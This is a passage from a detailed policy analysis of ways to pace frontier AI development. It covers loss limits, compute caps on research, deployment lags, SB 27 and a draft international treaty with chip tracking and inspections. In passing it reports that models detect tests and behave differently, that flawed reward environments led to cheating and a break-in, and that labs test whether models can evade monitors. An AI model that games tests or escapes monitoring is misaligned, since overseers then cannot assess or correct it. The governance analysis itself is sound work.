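A rule based on capability applies however a model becomes dangerous. It would have covered the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which came from reinforcement learning, and nobody has to revise it when training methods improve. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, pointed out in 2025 that such a rule also suits people who disagree about the future. Someone who doubts that models will ever help to build weapons can readily accept the rule, because they expect it never to apply. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024.

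All of this depends on good tests, and Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not on track to be good enough. One problem is that a test stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and no model would ever cross a legal threshold of 95%. A threshold of 90% would put GPT-4.1 in the same category as far stronger models from late 2026.

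Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts and testers run it 20 times. The chance that they see no successes is 0.95^20, or 36%. They would need 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A criminal who can run the model a thousand times would expect about 50 successes. The calculation assumes that the model performs as well as it can during tests, which testers can no longer take for granted because models often detect that they are being tested.

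Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

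The old commitment to pause had a weakness, because a company that pauses alone takes all the losses and does nothing to restrain its rivals. But a capability threshold that doesn't trigger a pause only marks the point at which a company should become concerned.

Both leading companies have since paused or delayed work. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Companies will therefore sometimes give up time for safety, but each company chose when to stop and restart, so rivals and regulators could not have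 planned around these pauses.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to take that choice away from individual companies. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September, he called for frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's to become "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Everyone would then share the burden of a pause. He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

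### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Two months later Pachocki suggested basing such a bar on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so limiting one limits the other. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* in December.

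Suppose the companies set the first limit at a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to begin. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, would be allowed. Before the next run, engineers would use small models to forecast its loss. If the forecast was 0.69, they would have to shrink the run or wait for better monitoring. Engineers also track the loss throughout pre-training, which is harder to do for most dangerous abilities, so they could still stop in time if the loss fell lower than forecast.

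Loss is also directly connected to monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because better pre-training lets models do more without writing anything down. A lower loss therefore tends to make a model both stronger and harder to monitor. This is a good reason to require developers to improve their monitoring before they lower the loss again, but it is little help in deciding where to set the limit.

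A METR employee whom thezvi quotes thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A compute threshold could cover DeepSeek's base model but miss the Magic model that matched its loss, while a loss limit would treat them alike.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in a commentary with the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Landymore reports that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence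 in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

Loss alone can't define a limit "relative to people". A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code has no fixed relation to what a human programmer can do, so somebody would have to use other tests to relate the two. Downes, who writes about education and technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which would stop a company at a definite number, but it is a fair criticism of limits that the companies could change by themselves. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks.

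### Kaplan's reply and the overhang problem

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He then gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. Similarly, Faisal reports that three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan thinks a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability, but a high loss doesn't guarantee a maximum, which a safety limit needs.

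Companies could also make their losses look worse on purpose. Kaplan thinks some changes in training would raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss on that text is infinite, even though it could be brilliant at everything else.

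A less obvious trick would be to train a model to always put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token. All the real tokens would then get 90% of their former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. The loss of OpenAI's internal model would rise from 0.732 to 0.837, making it look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. When the company ran the model, it could set the software to ignore the meaningless token.

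An auditor who looked at the model's predictions would quickly spot this one. Larsen and colleagues also want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give suspicious models a little extra training to bring out any hidden ability. But they admit some cases would have no clear answer. A company might have good engineering reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could alter the loss.

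Kaplan also worries that if a rule limits only pre-training, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks in which a model earns rewards, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The Hugging Face break-in fits this, since an earlier training run had rewarded elaborate cheating. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

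Larsen and colleagues call the result of that wait an overhang, meaning progress that a company has made but isn't yet using. If methods become three times as efficient during a one-year limit and the company ends up with four times as many chips, it can start a run with twelve times the effective compute of its last one on the day the limit ends. Thieves could also steal the unused methods, and a rival that ignored the limit could use them at once.

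The overhang objection is serious, but it applies in some form to most ways of slowing AI. Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress reduces safety by more than the delay improved it. Companies might also lift the limits gradually, or never. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a version that also limits the discovery of new pre-training methods. Even without that, they think a loss limit would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they expect such a party could fairly easily build a shared test text. Their main worry is that the limit would come too late, because base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

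Ivanov's open models kept improving at about half the usual pace when loss stayed the same, and he notes that half speed may even be the right amount of slowing. But companies under a loss limit would probably improve faster than that, because his models come from a period when nobody had a special reason to put all their effort into later training.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, where they could examine models that the public can't use. He hopes that regulators' scrutiny would discourage companies from gaming the measurements.

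His additions have their own difficulties. For overall ability, he suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Companies would therefore need a common test, just as they need a common text for loss. The speed-up from AI is even harder to measure. METR's results for Anthropic varied too much with the method to establish with confidence whether the company was above or below a limit of twice the old rate.

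The monitoring test, which checks whether a model can escape its monitors, is the most useful of the three. Pachocki's limits would rise only when developers can monitor their models, and this test measures whether they can. If a model can escape its monitors, its developer has a reason to stop, regardless of the model's loss.

### Limits on research effort

In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless someone worked this out. The same week, the AI Futures Project published one of the most detailed answers so far, a proposal to restrict the inputs to AI research regardless of its outputs.

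In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would first have each company log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also point to the code and data. The company would convert its use of different chips into a common unit and separate research that improves capability from everything else. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then check them. The paper gives illustrative totals with and without pacing.

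| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't raise capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The rule would restrict the top two rows, so their combined share at the example company would fall from 66% to 20%. The company could keep all its chips running, mostly for paying customers, which makes this kind of limit easier for a business to bear than an outright halt.

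The scope of a limit on capability research depends on how that research is defined. Dean and Larsen define it broadly as any work that improves capability at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes training runs, experiments on new methods, data preparation and the AI agents that do any of this work. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

To discourage false labels, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, the chance that all 30 picks missed it would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 55%. Random checks would therefore probably expose a large fraud but could easily miss a small one, and they work only if the auditor recognises a mislabelled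 project from its description.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. Besides false labels, they worry about computing power that a company uses elsewhere and leaves out of its logs. They estimate that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much. They would like the reports to carry legal liability, for instance as part of a company's financial disclosures, so that its directors would want to be sure of the figures before signing.

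Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay explosive, AI-driven growth in capability by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, research compute will return to its earlier level after about 13 months. The company then stays roughly 13 months behind where it would have been, so a percentage cap delays growth but doesn't stop it.

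How much the cap slows progress depends on who does the research. With Tadepalli's formula, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45, the same cut would slow the discovery of methods to about 51% of its former pace if the amount of research labour stayed constant. If AI agents did all the work, labour would shrink along with compute, because the agents run on the capped chips too, and the pace would drop to 23%. The cap therefore slows research more as companies automate it, which is when the cap's proponents most want it to work.

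This scheme also creates an overhang, because a company that left it could move its chips from serving customers back to research and have 4.4 times as much research compute almost immediately. Losing revenue and annoying customers might make a company hesitate, but one that thought it was about to win a race might not care.

The main alternative to a research cap is a deployment lag, a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day lag. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider much longer lags, which would leave researchers using models several months old. They judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. They hold this view tentatively and would push for whichever was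 politically easier.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a lag still requires audits, because a company could obey the waiting period on the chips that inspectors watch and run its newest model on others. Nearly every limit on research inputs has this weakness. Lifland and his colleagues designed the disclosure scheme, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a lag without knowing how all the chips are being used.

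### Rules for large developers

All these rules still need to specify which companies they cover. California's SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test. A new bill in the state would use research spending.

Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, SB 27, on December 8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it applies to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027 these companies would face a cap on the share of their compute that goes to frontier research. They would also have to wait for a set period before they used a new model to automate that research. (Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.)

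If a rule applies to the developer, a company that qualifies can't escape it by making its next model smaller. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below SB 53's compute threshold, but the company would come under SB 27 if even a fortieth of its compute spending went to research. A developer rule also covers models that a company never sells, and July's accident began with such a model. Companies know months ahead whether the rule will apply to them, and they already keep accounts.

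Spending is only an indirect sign of danger, however. A spending threshold treats a careful company and a reckless one with the same budget alike, and it misses a capable newcomer that spends little. Magic trained a model that beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro at competition mathematics for perhaps $5 million. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and chips 1.5-fold, a developer that spends $900 million every year will have 91 times as much effective compute after three years and still be exempt. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same level of capability.

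A company could also try to split itself up or shift research costs onto a partner. Tax and competition authorities have long dealt with such arrangements, so this is probably a smaller problem than manipulating loss or relabelling research jobs. Using each measure for a different purpose also helps. The bill uses spending to identify companies and a low compute threshold to exclude those that don't build large models, and it limits the research share.

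### The five yardsticks compared

| Yardstick | Known before training | Comparable across firms | Hard to game | Close to danger | Checkable by a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Capability tests | No | If firms share tests | Partly | Closest | Only with access to the model |
| Loss | Roughly | If firms share a text | No | Partly | Only with access to the model |
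| Research effort | Yes | If firms share definitions | With strong audits | Partly | Only with access to the logs |
| Developer's size or spending | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly |

A company can only roughly predict a model's loss before training, because forecasts from small runs are least reliable when the company tries something new, which is also when a regulator would most like to know about the training run.

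Training compute is rated only "partly" resistant to gaming because a developer can keep a strong model below the threshold by using a better training method or having a second company do some of the training. Capability tests get the same rating. A developer can't use a better training method to get round them, but it can test half-heartedly, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

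Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but they leave out who has access to a model, its propensity to cause harm, and the defences against that harm. Kaplan's test of whether a model can evade monitoring covers some of that gap. Research effort doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, but it affects how much time everyone has to find out, so it ranks above spending alone.

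The order in the last column is almost the reverse of that in the column before it. A foreign government can watch a data centre being built and estimate how many chips it holds. It can also read the accounts of a publicly traded company, though not those of a secret state laboratory. It would have to run the model, or trust someone who had, to measure capability or loss. Checking a research cap would require logs of every job run in the data centre, which would reveal customers' work and the company's most valuable ideas.

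## Whether limits could be verified across borders

If governments agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the others were complying. Training compute is probably the easiest measure for an outsider to check, because it depends on large machines that need buildings and electricity.

### Why compute seems governable

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and finished models. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need a lot of hardware and power. It is excludable, because governments can stop people from buying advanced chips. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. Advocates of international control also note that very few companies can make the chips.

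That last point still holds in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the circuits, still dominate their stages of production. TSMC also has no rival of similar scale in packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips at a handful of factories. China is building its own supply chain, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that production will stay concentrated enough to be useful until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

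Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

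Export controls keep chips from some buyers, but smugglers have taken large numbers into China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces the controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. Nvidia is not liable for where a chip goes after a distributor resells it, unless Nvidia knew of a plan to divert it. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving inspectors during a visit.

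Compute is easy to count at the factory but much harder to track afterwards, because outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own count of operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed plan for using these properties, a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. People could keep using existing AI, but the rules for new training would depend on the size of the run.

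| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

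These limits are far below the current frontier. DeepSeek used almost ten times the upper limit to pre-train V4 Pro, and xAI used about 500 times the upper limit for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave a margin for better methods. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and that navies scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

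Each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay where they were, under inspection. Owners of small clusters would have to move them to a monitored site but could keep using them remotely. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

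An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. Either member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could take part without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If someone reported a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Each country could face up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year.

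The consensus rule weakens this part of the draft because either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. The other superpower would still have satellites and spies, and would decide for itself what the refusal meant. It could also respond under another article, which allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a project trying to build superintelligence.

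### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

The 16-chip limit is meant to make an illegal training run too slow to be practical. In the 16-bit format that the draft uses as its standard, an H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 chips perform 6.4×10^15. At that rate, they would take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

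Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a faster 8-bit format. The table below uses the longer times and includes their view of how hard clusters of each size are to find and their schedule for registering them.

| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
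| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Possibly quite hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Hard | Year 2 |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the main rule in a month, and it is uncertain whether foreign agencies could find it. The treaty's 120-day deadline is also optimistic for the smallest clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to take until the second year.

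The five-year figure also assumes that a dangerous model needs 10^24 FLOP. Magic used only 1.58×10^23 FLOP to train the model that matched V4 Pro's base model at predicting private code. At the speed assumed in the five-year figure, 16 H100s could do that much computation in about nine and a half months. V4 Pro is not a superintelligence, and Magic's model was much weaker at mathematics. But the draft assumed that any model 16 chips could train in a realistic time would pose little risk, and that assumption is weaker than it was in 2025.

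The treaty's limits would keep getting weaker if training methods kept improving. At a threefold gain a year, a single chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and the treaty would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. They would also let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council agreed to keep it.

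*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less drastic remedy. Experts would regularly run a broad set of capability tests and lower the compute limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. This would keep the written limit up to date, but it would not make small clusters easier to find.

### Chips that are already out there

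Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips outside the system. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as compute requirements fall, because a small data centre looks much like any other building and there are far more buildings of that size to check.

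Even a very good search would miss many chips. If inspectors found 99.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, they would miss about 100,000. A project with that many chips of H100 speed in one place could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are answering people who would monitor only new chips because these will soon outnumber the old ones.

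They propose using many methods at once to find the chips. Police and tax authorities can demand sales records and interview technicians. Governments can buy chips from owners who would rather not move them, or offer cheap electricity at the monitored sites. Foreign agencies can watch for smuggling and unusual power use, and whistleblowers can report what governments and foreign agencies miss. Most of these methods work best when the country's government is honestly trying to find the chips. A state that wanted to keep some for itself would control the police, the records and the sites, so its rivals would have to rely on their own intelligence and on whistleblowers.

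Koopmanschap and Barten note that the search for untracked chips has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins, provided that every new chip then goes into a monitored site. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would slowly wear out and fall behind newer chips. Delaying the treaty makes the search harder, because factories add millions of untracked chips a year.

### Checking what known chips are doing

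Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms, from billing records to remote off-switches. This table gives its ratings for some of the main ones.

| Method | What it could show or do | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Registered chips are present | Usable now | Needs many inspectors |
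| Cloud companies' records | Who rents how many chips | Usable now | Misses chips that owners use themselves |
| Power monitoring | A site is computing heavily | Usable now | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Software that classifies workloads | A job is AI training | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Untested against deliberate deception |
| Location checks by signal delay | A chip is roughly where it should be | Near-term | Needs software on the chip |
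| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | A developer trained a model as declared | Needs research | Not yet secure or practical at frontier scale |
| Off-switches that need a renewed licence | Stop a chip that breaks the rules | Needs research | Someone has to hold the switch |
| Joint approval of each run by several governments | Stop any one country from training alone | Speculative | No prototype |

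Location checks are the most promising of the new methods. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think America could introduce the checks in about a year. Of the ten methods they examine, they rate only location checks, physical inspection and surprise requests to return a chip as highly effective. But location checks do not show what a chip is computing.

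Proof of training is a way to check the computation in a declared training run. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector can then repeat the training for one interval and check whether it produces the next saved copy. If the method works, it could show that the developer reported a run honestly, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared run.

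To rule out a second run, inspectors would have to account for all the work the chips did, which is harder at larger sites. In a month, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 useful operations, so an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP would take a tenth of their time. At the largest known data centre, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the same run would take less than a thousandth. Dean and Larsen hoped to keep the error in their audits of AI companies to about 6%, which at that site would be enough to miss more than 90 such runs a month.

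So inspectors can't rely on adding up totals and need a way to recognise training when it happens. In 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than ordinary use did, and Scher and colleagues suggest fitting slow cables so that a data centre could serve customers but not train large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this difference is shrinking. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. Software that analyses power use and data traffic has identified training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even a 5% error rate would be a burden, since a site running 10,000 harmless jobs a month would produce 500 false alarms.

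Meters built into the chips would help most, but they are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, China or others might be making enough of their own chips to ignore any requirement to include meters. Scher and colleagues, however, think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

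*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware should make cheating more expensive for companies and criminals than obeying the rules, which doesn't require it to be unbreakable. A state with its own laboratories could defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors could look for the damage. The greater risk, according to the paper, is that a state tampers with the design or manufacture of a whole generation of chips.

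Switching chips off is a crude method that also works today. The draft treaty requires owners to do this when inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, and it is much easier to check that a machine is off than to check what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for known sites. Governments would be reluctant to use it because the same chips serve paying customers, but having this option means that immature technology alone makes an agreement more expensive, not impossible.

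### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a way to verify limits without new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and the logs of every job, question employees, and walk around the data centres, but they couldn't change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own use. With this access, inspectors could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision.

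Carlsmith's worry that foreign inspectors would pass on secret methods also applies here. The article argues in reply that the rival can steal them even without inspectors. Employees change jobs and talk, spies can bribe them, and companies' computers are hard to defend against a state. How convincing this is depends on how much foreign agencies have already taken, which outsiders don't know. A government that thought its secrets were fairly safe would see admitting inspectors as a large concession, particularly if the same data centres did military work.

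The draft treaty tries to limit what inspectors learn. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and military or intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may find these exceptions unfair. The exceptions would also apply at the sites where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

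Whole-laboratory inspection is the best available way to check known companies, and governments could start it soon, but it would not detect undeclared laboratories. AI Frontiers expects factory records, satellite pictures and electricity data to reveal any large hidden project. That is reasonable for a project with 100,000 chips but doubtful for one with 1,000.

### Why research is harder to monitor than chips

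Restrictions on AI research are hard to verify because ideas use no electricity and can be sent by email. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to help enforce the draft treaty's ban on research into more capable or more efficient AI. He cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That work would have fitted within the treaty's 16-chip limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

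He also gives reasons for some optimism. Researchers eventually need a big cluster to test their ideas, because many ideas fail at larger scale, as Magic's engineers found. If the big clusters are inspected, reviewers can read the training code and look for methods unknown before the treaty. Someone might develop a new method in secret but would then have trouble using it at scale.

The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. Most would obey a law, especially one with prison sentences. He guesses informally that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Rewards for whistleblowers could expose some of the remaining work. America's financial regulator pays them 10% to 30%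 of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

Interviews, protection for whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees are ready to use. Automatic review of a laboratory's code needs more development, because inspectors would have to know that they were seeing all the code and that nobody could trick the AI reviewing it. Checks on how chips are used need the most work. Scher is uncertain how easy the whole task would be.

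Progress in AI since the draft appeared has made verification harder. A secret project used to need both chips and experts, and any of the experts could reveal it. As AI takes over research, the project needs fewer people, and eventually perhaps only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher and colleagues could focus on training because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously speed up AI research much. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, that is no longer true. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were being asked to do, which Scher and colleagues said would be much harder and was a reason not to wait.

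### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nearly every proposal borrows from nuclear arms control. Uranium and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, are expensive to produce, come from a few suppliers and can be counted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material at more than 700 declared sites, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals as well as inspectors. A chip register with cameras and visits would work in much the same way. America and the Soviet Union also inspected each other's missile sites despite deep distrust, and a 1987 treaty let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years.

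Rivals can also test verification methods before they have to rely on them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a past verification experiment that helped arms control agreements progress. Avellar and Grunewald see American export controls as a similar opportunity, since officials could try out location checks and inspections on exported chips now and later use those that work in a treaty.

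The comparison with nuclear controls fails in other ways. Nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, and chips don't. Stolen model weights can be copied any number of times, unlike stolen plutonium. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Millions of AI chips are already in private hands and in daily commercial use, whereas governments kept tight control of nuclear material from the start.

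The Non-Proliferation Treaty is often counted as a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues want a treaty that never fails, because they think a single superintelligence could kill everyone. No arms control system has met that standard, and this one would have to meet it with objects that are harder to detect. Someone who thinks a few years' delay is valuable could accept a much less reliable system.

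An AI treaty could start with a limit that present methods can check, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did for nuclear testing. That treaty left underground tests legal because the parties had difficulty detecting them. Suppose satellites might miss a single site with 10,000 H100s. That site could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in nine and a half months, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10^27, which is more than any known run has used so far. Satellites and factory records might therefore be enough to police a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP, but a ban at 10^24 would need inspectors inside the buildings. The higher limit would be easier to agree on but would achieve less, since leading developers already build strong models with far less compute.

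## Whether institutions can keep pace or development must slow

Even a limit that inspectors can check has no effect until somebody passes it, pays the inspectors and starts enforcing it. The European Union took more than five years to do this with its AI Act. Over the last four years, OpenAI has trained a new model about every four months.

### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, with no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. Negotiators agreed on rules for such models, including the compute threshold, in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, developers' duties began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The Act binds every company that offers a model in the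 EU, wherever the company is based.

American states have been quicker. California's legislature received its first frontier AI bill in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and a milder law took effect in January 2026. New York's bill dates from March 2025, and the final law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply only to developers of very large models.

The table shows how much AI changes during periods of this length if each year training efficiency triples and the largest training runs grow fourfold.

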